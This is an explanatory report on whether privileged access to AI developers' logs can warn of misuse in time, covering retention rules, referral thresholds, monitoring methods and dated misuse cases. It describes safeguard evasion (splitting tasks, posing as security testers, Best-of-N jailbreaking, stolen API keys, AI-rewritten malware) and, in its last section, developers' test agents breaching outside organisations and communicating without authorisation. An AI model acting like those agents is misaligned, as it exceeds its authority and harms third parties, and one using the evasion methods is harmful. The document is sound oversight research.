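# Would privileged access to AI developers' internal records give timely warning of misuse?

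## What are a developer's internal records, and when is a warning timely?

Everything a user types into a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini passes through servers that the developer controls. The developer stores much of this text, along with the account details behind each conversation, the alerts that its monitoring software raises, and the notes that staff make when they investigate an alert. Together these are the developer's internal records. They can show a person preparing an attack, a fraud or a break-in before anyone is harmed. Reading them requires privileged access, which some staff have as part of their job and which outsiders, such as auditors or regulators, have to obtain.

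Developers' internal records sometimes do give warning of violence. In September 2026, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic detected the messages and contacted the authorities, and she was then arrested on a charge of making written threats. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) compares this case with the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI also had a warning sign in its records and had suspended the attacker's account in June 2025, but it had not told the police.

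### What the records contain

*FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) applies digital forensics, the study of the traces that people and programs leave on computers, to AI systems. It catalogues the traces that an AI system produces over its life, so that investigators know where to look. For a system in use, these include the user's inputs, the model's outputs, and text that the model generates but the user may never see, such as the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before they answer. They also include usage and billing logs and tool calls, in which a model runs a program, changes a file or hands part of a task to another model. Staeves and colleagues point out that oddities in the usage and billing logs can be an early indicator of misuse, and are sometimes the only evidence available when investigators can't access the model itself.

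The same authors judge established forensic methods to be good enough for working out what a user did and intended. This is only partly encouraging, because a forensic investigator normally starts from a known crime or suspect, which a developer looking for trouble among ordinary conversations doesn't have.

Developers create a second layer of records by examining this raw material. Automated systems flag accounts or conversations for review, reviewers write notes on what they read, and investigators build files on serious cases. Ideally, someone also records what the company decided and why. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), an internal auditor would want evidence from both layers: logs of query content, access patterns and security events, and incident reports that analyse root causes. A log entry can exist moments after an event,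 but an incident report documents confirmed misuse, so it exists only once someone has read the log, understood it and finished an inquiry. Someone whose access begins with incident reports will therefore tend to learn about harm, and seldom about the preparation for it.

Developers also log, or could log, their own use of their models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies run their most advanced models in-house for weeks or months before any release. For example, from 24 February 2026 Anthropic internally used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, and it announced the model on 7 April. Staff may also work with variants that lack the usual safety filters. Outsiders know little about how closely companies monitor this use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose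 About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers disclose, among other things, their interaction logging and monitoring techniques.

Developers keep some of these records only briefly. For example, OpenAI keeps its API's abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). Other companies' software uses the API to call OpenAI's models.

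### Misuse and unauthorised agent action

Misuse is the use of an AI system by a person or group to cause harm or prepare to cause it. An employee who asks an unfiltered in-house model for help with a weapon is misusing it, just as a member of the public would be. An unauthorised agent action, by contrast, is a harmful act by an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) that no user or employee asked for. Delaney and colleagues draw a similar line between insider threats and "autonomous AI misbehaviour". Their examples of such misbehaviour include a model that tries to copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) out of the company, or that sabotages the training of its successor.

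The damage can be the same in both cases, since a rogue employee could steal the weights too, but the signs appear in different places. A person who plans harm may reveal the intent in words, and police can visit that person. When an agent acts on its own, the user's request may be innocent, the evidence is in the tool calls and the hidden reasoning, and the remedy is to stop the agent. Telling the two apart may get harder. Staeves and colleagues expect that as systems become more autonomous, their outputs will no longer relate directly to a particular user input, and investigators will need to establish what caused an action before they can attribute it to anyone.

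### From a flag to a response

Cheon and colleagues compared the public policies of six large American developers and found that only OpenAI states that people decide whether to report a user to the police. OpenAI describes this process in *Our commitment to community safety*, a post of 28 April 2026. The post is the company's own account, and the journalist Harrison Dupré observed in *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post* that it came out a day before seven lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge became public.

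OpenAI says it first screens content with automated tools: classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material. When one of these tools flags an account or conversation, trained staff review the exchange itself, the conversation around it and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They have limited access to user information, through secure systems. They can dismiss the flag, find a breach of the rules, or escalate the case. If they find an offence that merits a ban, OpenAI aims to disable all of the user's accounts immediately.

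OpenAI escalates a small subset of cases to a longer investigation, which rates the overall risk against structured criteria. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", the company notifies the police. This is OpenAI's referral threshold, the evidence of danger it requires before it reports a user on its own initiative. A user can meet it without specifying a target, a means and a time. In an earlier post, *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI said only that it "may" refer imminent threats of serious physical harm, and that it was not referring users who were a danger to themselves.

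The April post is less clear about who takes the decision. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed insiders, describes a meeting in the summer of 2025 where staff from investigations, operations, product policy and legal went through about ten cases to settle the criteria. The investigators wanted far more referrals than the 15 to 30 or so that the company then made in a year, and the lawyers argued for users' privacy. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports the company's count for July to September and fairly criticizes OpenAI for giving no baseline. Annualized, that count is more than twenty times the leaked figure, but it doesn't show precision, the share of referrals that concern a real danger.

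After the decision come disclosure and response, and here the company no longer controls the pace. A news report that Rijo summarises gives an idea of the route. A farmer in Brazil allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT his plans to kill his son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, the FBI told Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and an arrest followed. (His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that investigators received only the man's queries, without ChatGPT's replies.)

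A developer can respond to some harms without passing a warning to anyone else. Anthropic, which develops Claude, lists six steps on its *Threat Intelligence* page: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen, share. Disruption means banning the accounts, and it comes before sharing information with governments, which Anthropic does "when relevant". A ban can hinder a criminal who needs the model to write malicious code, and the developer can impose it alone, but it does much less to stop a shooting by someone who already has a gun.

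Police can also request the records. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 government requests for data other than content, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests between January and June 2026. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* gives 224, 75 and 10 for the preceding half-year, and the company disclosed data in response to only one of those ten emergency requests. But a request presupposes that the police already suspect someone, as Cheon and colleagues stress, whereas a referral starts with the company's own suspicion.

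Regulators mostly receive documents the developer has written for them, such as periodic risk reports and notices of serious incidents. Delaney and colleagues recommend putting anything about insider threats in a confidential annex, because publishing who can access what would help a dishonest employee. Auditors and outside evaluators generally see what the developer has agreed to show them, which can range from a finished report to the logs themselves.

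### The timing test

The warning window is the time between the first recorded sign of misuse and the harm. The delay is everything that uses it up. A warning is timely only if

detection + review + decision + disclosure + response < warning window

with escalation counted as part of the decision. Take an invented case. A user leaves the first sign in a conversation on day 0 and will carry out an attack on day 21.

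| Step | Days it takes | Finished on day | Fails if it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 | 2 | 5 days |
| Review | 3 | 5 | 6 days |
| Decision | 5 | 10 | 8 days |
| Disclosure | 1 | 11 | 4 days |
| Response | 7 | 18 | 10 days |

The police act on day 18, three days before the attack. A three-day overrun at any single step uses up that margin. If the lawyers want a second opinion and the decision takes eight days instead of five, the police act on the day of the attack, day 21, even though every other step kept to schedule. Three days is a larger relative delay for some steps than for others. Disclosure would have to take four times as long as planned, while the police response would only have to run less than 50% over.

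Better access to the records would not shorten the response itself. In this example, if someone had read the sign on day 0, understood it and told the police within the hour, that would have saved eleven days, but the response would still have taken seven. With a warning window of a week or less, no arrangement for reading the records would have made the warning timely.

Waiting for danger to look imminent before making a referral can make the warning too late. Suppose the company waits for this, and the user first mentions a date on day 15. Disclosure then ends on day 16 and the response on day 23, two days late. Cheon and colleagues treat imminence as a normal condition for referral but would relax it in narrow cases, because a strict rule would miss a user who is plainly preparing an attack but has named no day. OpenAI's flexible criteria allow the same judgement.

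Nobody inside a company can do this calculation in advance, because they don't know when the harm will happen. Outsiders have a different problem, because OpenAI's April post doesn't say how long any step takes (the closest it comes is the aim of banning offenders "immediately"). The figures therefore have to come from cases whose dates emerged later.

### Recorded, understood, received

A warning can be late or missing because the sign of misuse wasn't recorded, because no one understood it, or because it didn't reach anyone able to act. It helps to consider these causes separately.

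Understanding the records is harder than it looks from the table. OpenAI concedes in its April post that a single message may seem harmless while a pattern across several conversations suggests something worse. It is also working to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time, which it calls a difficult, long-term challenge, and has tested what it calls safety summaries as part of that work. Some of the long warning windows that people find after a disaster are therefore shorter than they look, because people count from the first message that fits the story, even if no one reading it that day could have seen a warning in it.

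Who can act on a warning depends on the harm. For a hacking campaign that runs through the model, it may be an employee who can close accounts. For an agent acting on its own, it is an engineer who can shut it down, and for a planned shooting it is usually the police. According to the account Mint relays, OpenAI's investigators had read the worrying conversations and wanted to report more of them, so in those cases another reader of the logs would have repeated their work.

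Privileged access cannot recover what the developer never stored, but it may improve understanding of the stored records if the new reader has more time or skill than the staff who looked first. Unless that reader is free to pass on a warning, access won't help it reach anyone new who can act on it. For example, an auditor whose contract forbids telling anyone outside the company can warn only the company.

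## What misuse do the logs record, and what do they miss?

Logs can show parts of a crime that its victims never see. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a recruitment fraud aimed at job seekers, mainly in Eastern Europe. The operators posed as hiring managers from real companies. They pasted in clumsy English and asked Claude to rewrite it as a native speaker would. A job seeker would have seen only the polished message, but Claude had also received the draft, along with requests for interview questions and a more convincing story.

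In the Florida case the user stated her intent, but elsewhere a reviewer has to infer it from many requests. Anthropic banned a skilled programmer who had asked Claude to rewrite a data-collecting tool, write scripts and improve a search interface. The company concedes that an honest programmer might want any of these, but together they served a plan to get into security cameras with leaked passwords. Another user, a novice, began with simple scripts and ended with a program for producing malware meant to evade detection. The conversations recorded the tools becoming more capable before Anthropic had any confirmation that the user had deployed them.

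Logs can also show that accounts that look separate from the outside are connected. An "influence-as-a-service" business ran more than 100 fake personas on Facebook and Twitter/X, and it used Claude to decide which posts each persona should like, share or ignore. The real people they interacted with saw unrelated strangers with political opinions, while Anthropic could see that one operator ran them all. Accounts held with the developer itself can be harder to link. A banned user may open a new account (the Tumbler Ridge attacker had a second one), and a thief who uses a company's stolen credentials appears in the log under that company's name.

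Anthropic picked these cases to illustrate trends, and it confirmed real-world effects only for the influence operation. It gives no date for the first suspicious request in any of them, so readers can't tell how early someone could have recognised the signs.

### How long the records last

OpenAI keeps its API's abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs, for up to 30 days. According to its API documentation, it may keep them longer if the law requires it or if this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or a third party from harm. Some API features also store conversations for purposes other than abuse monitoring, in some cases until the customer deletes them, so an investigator might still find conversations there that have expired from the abuse logs.

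Anthropic's terms depend on the product. In its consumer apps, a conversation stays until the user deletes it, and then leaves the company's back-end storage within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. If an automated system flags the chat as a breach of the rules, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. (If the user allows training on the chats, it may also keep de-identified copies for up to five years, but those would be of little use to someone trying to find a dangerous person.)

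Anthropic's documents conflict on how long it keeps API conversations. *How long do you store my organization’s data?* says the company deletes them within 30 days, which implies that it may have the text until then. *API and data retention* says the company doesn't retain conversation content by default, except for its "Covered Models". An investigator looking for an ordinary, unflagged API conversation on day 20 might find it under the first policy but would find nothing under the second.

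Covered Models are those that Anthropic considers capable enough to need extra safeguards. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists only versions of Claude Mythos, which is limited to approved partners, and Claude Fable, which is generally available. Since 9 June 2026, the company has required at least 30 days' retention by default for these models on every platform that offers them.

| Service | Ordinary conversations | Flagged conversations | How to have less stored |
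|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in abuse logs | Longer if necessary to prevent harm | Approved contracts that keep content out of the logs |
| Claude API, most models | Up to 30 days, or none by default (the documents differ) | Up to 2 years | Approved zero-retention contract |
| Claude API, Covered Models | At least 30 days | Up to 2 years | Temporary exemption for eligible businesses |
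| Claude consumer apps | Until the user deletes them, plus up to 30 days | Up to 2 years | Deleting the chat |

*Beyond Training*'s survey of vendor documentation gives 90 days for standard abuse monitoring on Google's Vertex AI platform and 60 days for designated models, including some from Anthropic.

Planning an attack can take longer than these periods. In another invented case, a man uses a chatbot that an outside company built on a developer's API.

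| Date | What happens | Log expires after 30 days, on |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | He writes that his former employer will suffer for firing him | 1 April |
| 25 March | He asks when offices like his old one are busiest | 24 April |
| 28 April | He asks about visitor parking near the building | 28 May |
| 12 May | He attacks the office | |

On 29 April a worried friend contacts the developer, and a reviewer opens the account. The only message left is a question about parking, which doesn't look like a warning. With 60-day retention, the reviewer would have found all three messages, though the first would have disappeared two days later. With 90-day retention, the first message would have survived until 31 May. The warning window was 71 days long, but the surviving log covers only the last 14 days of it.

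The longer retention period for flagged conversations would have preserved the 2 March message if a classifier had flagged it that day. It does not help preserve messages that look suspicious only after later ones arrive.

### Contracts that store nothing

Under a zero data retention (ZDR) contract, the developer doesn't store a customer's prompts or the model's responses once it has answered the request. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer this to approved businesses that use their APIs. Anthropic excludes its consumer apps, so ZDR doesn't cover a person who types threats into the Claude app. The gap in the logs concerns businesses, their staff and the people who use software those businesses build.

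OpenAI also offers a weaker version, Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps the customer's content out of the abuse logs but lets more of the API's features store data. Customers on either plan are responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's rules. Someone with privileged access to OpenAI's records would then depend on how carefully those customers monitor their own users.

Zero-retention contracts have exceptions. Anthropic may still keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years, and it always keeps the results of its safety classifiers. From a score alone, an investigator can learn that something happened, but not what the user wrote. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse. It also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention for a particular customer and model if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It can then store and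 read what its classifiers flag, but it notifies the customer in writing beforehand, which would warn a customer that was itself the threat.

The more serious problem is that a safety system without stored data can't easily compare today's request with last week's. OpenAI concedes in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing checks for ZDR customers evaluate each interaction individually. Anthropic had responded to the same difficulty by requiring retention for its most capable models. Axios contrasted the two approaches in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) when OpenAI announced its alternative on 19 August.

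OpenAI calls the alternative Private Safety Processing. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions, while the text stays on the customer's infrastructure or under encryption keys that only the customer holds. If the systems find something, OpenAI learns the category and severity of the alert but doesn't see the text. The customer gets the full alert and can share more with OpenAI.

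Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that analyses a rolling window of traffic. Customers can choose to keep the data in their own cloud account. The system sends alerts directly to the customer, whose staff review them, and no one at Anthropic needs to read anything. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. Until it is ready, eligible businesses can use the Fable models with zero retention for their internal applications.

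Both designs should catch more than checks on single requests, but they leave the readable evidence with the customer. An auditor with full access to OpenAI's records might find a severity rating and then have to ask the customer for the conversation. That could work well if the customer is a bank whose employee is misusing the model, or whose credentials someone has stolen, since the bank has good reason to investigate. It works badly if the customer is careless or is planning the harm.

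### Misuse outside one developer's view

Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. The conversations then stay on the user's machine, and the developer has no log of them. The user can also retrain the model to remove its built-in safeguards. *Beyond Training* rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or control the use of AI models and finds that fifteen rest on technology already in commercial use. But its ratings are based on evidence from commercial providers, and it says that models run on people's own hardware limit what these methods can cover.

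Open models probably matter more for some crimes than others. A fraudster who only wants better English doesn't need the most capable model, but someone attempting a difficult break-in may have more reason to use a leading commercial one, which would leave a log.

Closed models could create a similar gap. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) points out that companies could move to models that run on users' devices, or to homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it. The provider could not then access the conversations unless someone seized the device.

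He also argues that banned users can move to another company's model, or use several from the start to avoid detection. He offers no documented case, but if the man in the invented example had sent each of his three messages to a different developer, each would have seen only one, however long it kept its logs.

Use of a single developer's model can leave records in several places. When a business reaches Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service or the Google-managed version on Google Cloud, the cloud company processes the data. Anthropic says retained conversations stay in the cloud provider's environment. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, blocks requests to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unless the customer turns on the "provider data share" setting, which suggests that Anthropic receives some data. An auditor at Anthropic should still ask which platforms the company's records cover before concluding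 that a suspicious user isn't in them.

### Requests that look harmless

Some attacks are visible only across many requests, even when one company has all of them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "Best-of-N jailbreaking", in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards. A reviewer may dismiss one refused request, but hundreds in a row are hard to explain innocently. Anthropic adds that its classifiers can detect state espionage and data extortion campaigns only by looking across many requests. OpenAI mentions people who disguise threats as routine research or coordinate across accounts.

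Fiction causes a different difficulty, because a log records the user's words but may not reveal the intent that a warning depends on. Novelists, screenwriters and players of role-playing games write about violence all the time, and the log of an innocent scene may closely resemble that of a fantasy someone means to act on. More data may help, for example if the names of real people and places begin to appear in the story, but it may also contain only more fiction.

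### Searching logs too large to read

Developers can't have people read every conversation, so classifiers screen them first. The classifiers flag some harmless conversations and miss some harmful ones. The misses can include harms that nobody defined for them in advance and harms that come from many small requests.

Anthropic's researchers published a method called Clio in December 2024 to find patterns they hadn't specified beforehand. It works in four steps:

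1. A language model reads each conversation and extracts a few features, such as the language and a short description of the task. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. A program converts the descriptions into lists of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers, and groups those that lie close together.
3. A model writes a title and summary for each group, again without private details. Clio discards groups that are too small.
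4. A model sorts the groups into broader categories, which analysts can browse from the general to the specific.

The researchers tested Clio on artificial conversations in several languages. They already knew the topics, and Clio recovered the mix with 94% accuracy. This is good evidence that Clio can describe what a large population of users is doing, but much weaker evidence that it can find one dangerous person among them. The third step makes that harder because it keeps only groups that are large enough, and a lone plotter may not belong to one.

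Clio is better at detecting misuse coordinated across many accounts. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts that produced spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts' similar prompts revealed the network. The researchers also compared Clio's results with those of the company's classifiers, and found that the classifiers had flagged some harmless conversations, including some about role-playing games, and missed some harmful translation requests.

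Hierarchical summarisation, which Anthropic described in early 2025, is better suited to long strings of actions. The company developed it for "computer use", where Claude operates a computer by clicking and typing. A model summarises each interaction, then summarises those summaries to give an overview of how the tool is being used, and human reviewers look into the patterns that seem harmful. This can reveal, for example, a click farm, which generates fake clicks on adverts or posts. A classifier that judged clicks one at a time would probably miss it, because each click looks harmless on its own.

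Anthropic says in its 2025 misuse report that both methods, together with classifiers, helped it detect, investigate and ban the accounts behind the fraud, the camera project and the other cases. It calls this work a safety net for harms that its standard detection hadn't caught. It doesn't say which method found which account, or how long any account had been active when it was found.

The main change since then has been to compare interactions across time and accounts, which is why Anthropic wanted its 30-day retention rule. Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards extend this to customers who won't let the developer hold their data. Neither company reported in its announcement how often its new system catches misuse, and Anthropic didn't say whether its system uses Clio or hierarchical summarisation.

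What people get to read also depends largely on the software. For businesses that used to have zero retention and now use Covered Models, Anthropic says that by default none of its staff can open the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a log that they can't alter records each access. This protects privacy, but a reviewer who has to wait for a flag can't catch misuse that the software misses, and neither could an outsider with the same access.

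### Which misuse leaves an early trace

Logs are most likely to give early warning when one person prepares to cause harm over days or weeks in a consumer app, using one account and plain words. The developer then has the text before the harm occurs, and usually keeps it until the user deletes it. Someone who builds hacking tools with a commercial model can leave a similar trail, if the developer can compare requests over time.

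Fraud and influence campaigns may leave plenty of evidence in one developer's logs, but much of it appears when the harm is already under way. A scammer posing as a recruiter, for example, may ask a model to improve a message and send it within minutes. Nobody could review the log in time to protect the first job seeker, though a quick ban might protect many later targets.

If someone splits a plot between several companies, each company sees only a fragment, which may mean nothing by itself. If someone needs only one ordinary fact from a chatbot and keeps the reason private, no reviewer could distinguish that record from other users' records. No developer has any record if that person uses an open model at home.

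## How soon have developers noticed harm recorded in their own logs?

An outsider can work out how quickly a developer noticed harm only by knowing when the user left the first sign of it in the logs and when someone at the company saw it. Developers rarely publish both dates. Most of the misuse cases with any useful dates come from Anthropic, whose threat intelligence team writes reports about accounts it has banned. Outsiders can't check these reports against the logs. The team calls each hostile user or group a Generative Threat Group, or GTG, and gives it a number.

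### Two hacking campaigns in 2025

The GTG-1002 case has the clearest timetable. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company noticed in mid-September 2025 that a group was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to spy on about 30 organisations. These included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. Over the next ten days, Anthropic worked out how far the campaign reached. It banned accounts as it found them, told affected organisations where it thought it appropriate, and contacted the authorities. The public learned of the campaign on 13 November, about two months after Anthropic did.

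Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, but it noticed too late for some of the victims. Its investigators confirmed a handful of break-ins, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) noted in a letter to the company that these happened before Anthropic disrupted the campaign. The hackers had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they split the work into small technical tasks that each looked harmless. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing under oath that the hackers had put significant resources into evading detection. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. Detection that depends on sustained activity will usually come after the attackers have reached their first victims.

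Ten days is also long compared with a single break-in. In one example Anthropic gives, Claude took one to four hours to scan a target, find a weakness and get in, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In another, Claude took two to six hours to copy and sort a database, with five to twenty minutes of human review. At this pace, the group could go from the first scan to the stolen data in three to ten hours, not counting the steps in between. Even if Anthropic had read the first suspicious request at the end of the day it arrived, the victim might already have lost its data.

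A few months earlier, Anthropic had found a less automated criminal operation, GTG-2002, which used Claude Code to break into victims' networks (Anthropic, 2025). *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2025) calls it large-scale extortion, and *Cybercriminals Exploit Anthropic’s AI in Global Extortion Campaign* (Constantinescu, 2025) notes that it targeted at least 17 organisations. Anthropic dates its findings to June 2025 and published them in August. The figure of 17 covers the whole operation, so it doesn't show how many organisations had been targeted before Anthropic noticed.

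### Hours to break in, weeks on a stolen key

After GTG-1002, Anthropic said it was prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. It's hard to tell whether these systems have helped, because Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) seldom dates the first request or says when staff noticed. The report covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and it describes far more cases than the earlier reports. Anthropic published it on 10 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

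GTG-20006, which Anthropic connects to the Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard, shows how much can happen in that undated interval. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and took mail records from at least eight. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected it. The developer's logs are therefore more important as a source of warning, because the victims' own defences may stop working soon after an update. But Anthropic does not say when the group started using Claude or when anyone noticed.

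The same report has better information about speed in its account of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. Anthropic banned several groups of users it suspects are affiliates. In one attack, they went from a single stolen developer token (a digital pass that lets software log in) to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

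These affiliates also stole API keys from companies they broke into, and used them to run their own attacks. An API key is a string of characters that a customer's software sends with each request so that the developer knows whose account to charge. Anyone who has the key can use the model as if they were the customer. The affiliates used one key for roughly three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform, continued attacking a nonprofit and worked on a website for selling stolen payment cards.

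Anthropic stresses that the thieves took these keys from customers' systems and never compromised its own. It says a stolen key gives a criminal something to sell, free use of the model, and cover. The cover matters for a warning because a reviewer who looks for suspicious new accounts will find only an established customer with a good record. In spring 2026 a lone French-speaking hacktivist, GTG-50029, made detection harder still by building a tool that switched between stolen keys and mixed the attacks with the owners' ordinary traffic. The hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets.

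The owner of an API key may be better placed than the developer to notice its misuse. A retailer knows that its customer-service chatbot shouldn't be scanning other companies' networks, and it may see unexpected charges on its bill. The developer can recognise an attack from the requests, but it may not know what the customer normally does. Ideally, the two would compare what they know.

The three-week figure establishes only that the thieves had the key for long enough to attack several organisations, while a takeover could take as little as three hours. It may not be Anthropic's detection delay, because the company doesn't say who ended the use of the key or why. Its staff may have spotted the attacks in the second week and watched to find the other accounts, or the owner may have cancelled the key without telling anyone.

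### The first victim and the ones after

Someone reading the logs could help the first victim only by spotting the attacker's preparation, which lasted just hours in the fastest of these attacks. There was more time to protect later victims. One criminal, GTG-50020, stole keys from a company that supplies AI services and then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. If the attacks were evenly spaced, one came every 3.2 hours. A ban 24 hours after the first attack would then have been too late for seven or eight of the companies but could have spared the other 22 or so. A ban after 72 hours could have spared only seven or eight.

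This calculation assumes that a ban stops the attacker, but a ban often works only briefly. GTG-50020 switched to its victims' keys whenever it obtained them, so banning its original account would have achieved little. Anthropic describes a worse case, in which a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on chikungunya, a virus that causes fever and severe pain. The research would have altered the virus's ability to spread and to evade the immune system. The request, blocked in May 2026, had come through a platform that served dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. That same month, staff investigated, banned all the associated accounts and told governments and other AI companies.

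By the standards of these reports that was quick, but the platform's operator regained access within days. The operator then changed the platform so that it sent biology questions to other companies' models, which were more willing to answer. The platform's users also continued to reach Claude through partners with zero-retention contracts. (Anthropic doesn't claim that these researchers intended harm, and the research could also have helped with vaccines.)

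For some harms, telling the victim matters more than banning the attacker. Anthropic found evidence that GTG-1002 had passed its access to victims' systems on to other teams. Those teams could stay inside a network after Anthropic had banned every Claude account involved, and only the victim could remove them. Similarly, the ShinyHunters affiliates collected login tokens belonging to 40 or more companies, which could cancel the tokens if they learned of the theft before anyone used them. Anthropic says it contacted victims in the ShinyHunters cases but does not say how soon.

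A ban also cannot take back what a user has finished building. A consultant in Mali used Claude to write software for a surveillance system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. Banning the consultant stopped further design work, but the system kept running because it uses a local AI model on the operator's own computers. A warning would have been most useful while the consultant was still writing the software.

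### When preparation takes longer

Developers have a better chance of catching misuse early when it takes weeks or months to prepare, and Anthropic sometimes did. In June 2026 it banned an account that was building a commercial system for profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf. The project was still at its pilot stage, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used the later stages on real targets. Anthropic also stopped a user in Kenya who was producing fake grassroots posts, some of them about the 2027 general election, before the posts reached any real audience. The first warning in the Kenyan case came from OpenAI, which noticed a banned user returning to its own service and shared a tip.

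OpenAI's records may have provided a similar warning about the Brazilian farmer, whom police arrested before any attack. If the allegation against him is true, this warning passed the timing test, even if OpenAI noticed nothing until the second month of his conversations.

Anthropic says that it disrupted a French company's influence operation early, before the operation could build an authentic audience. By then the operation had published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news websites. Most of its accounts on X dated from June and July 2025, and Anthropic's report covers only activity that it stopped from December onwards, so the network had existed for at least four months. The disruption was early in the sense that matters most for preventing harm, because few real people had engaged with the articles, but it might be considered slow as a measure of how quickly Anthropic read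 its logs.

Anthropic also writes that it detected signs of coordination on 11 September 2025, when the websites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other. If its staff noticed that day, at least eleven weeks passed before they stopped the operation. But that may only be the date the articles were published, and investigators could have read them much later.

The same method gives a rough limit in two more cases. A former editor at Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to write news articles and spread false claims about Moldova's president before the election of 28 September 2025. It isn't clear whether Claude wrote the false claims. Anthropic can't have stopped this person before December, so any action came at least nine weeks after the vote. In the other case, a group of Russian freelancers began writing software for a swarm of attack drones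 in mid-May 2026. Anthropic banned them by the end of August, within about three and a half months. By then they had loaded code onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic doesn't report that they had built a working swarm.

A long project can still reach a dangerous stage before anyone stops it. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software for missiles and rockets, splitting the work across sessions so that no single one revealed the whole plan. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group still had access to Claude when it test-fired a guided rocket. The rocket apparently failed, and the group returned to Claude within hours to find out why. It had also built simulation tools that could run without Claude. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

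### When the developer's own agents did the damage

Developers also log the tests they run on their own agents. In 2026 some of these agents broke into the systems of organisations they had not been asked to attack. These unauthorised actions are evidence of how quickly a company reads its records, but they are weak evidence of how well it catches misuse, because the company had set up the tests itself and knew whose activity it was looking at. It also had no criminal customer to identify and no customer's privacy to weigh against an investigation. If a company is slow to notice harm under these conditions, there is little reason to expect it to be faster when a skilled attacker is hidden among millions of users.

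Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, discovered that an AI agent had breached its systems and announced this on 16 July, before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and the company found its agents' likely involvement on 20 July. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

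In a letter to Anthropic on 2 September, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) cites OpenAI's report as acknowledging that an internal team saw the models communicating without authorisation in late May. Nobody escalated the significance of this. The attack came about six weeks later, so the team's observation could have given ample warning. More access to the logs would not have helped that team, because its members had already seen the activity. They, or someone they told, needed to recognise what it meant. The activity may have looked minor in May, and its connection to a break-in may be obvious only now.

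Anthropic also had breaches, in tests dating back to April. Casar, citing the company's reply to his questions, says the earliest went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts of 141,006 test runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. By 30 July it had found and disclosed breaches of three organisations, Anadolu Agency reported. The company therefore took at most a week to find breaches that had been in its records for up to three months.

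Casar, a critic, argues that nothing in the reply suggests Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught these incidents. The dates don't support "ever", since the company might have searched its transcripts later for another reason. But the timing does suggest that a competitor's announcement prompted the search, and Casar cites no earlier internal alarm.

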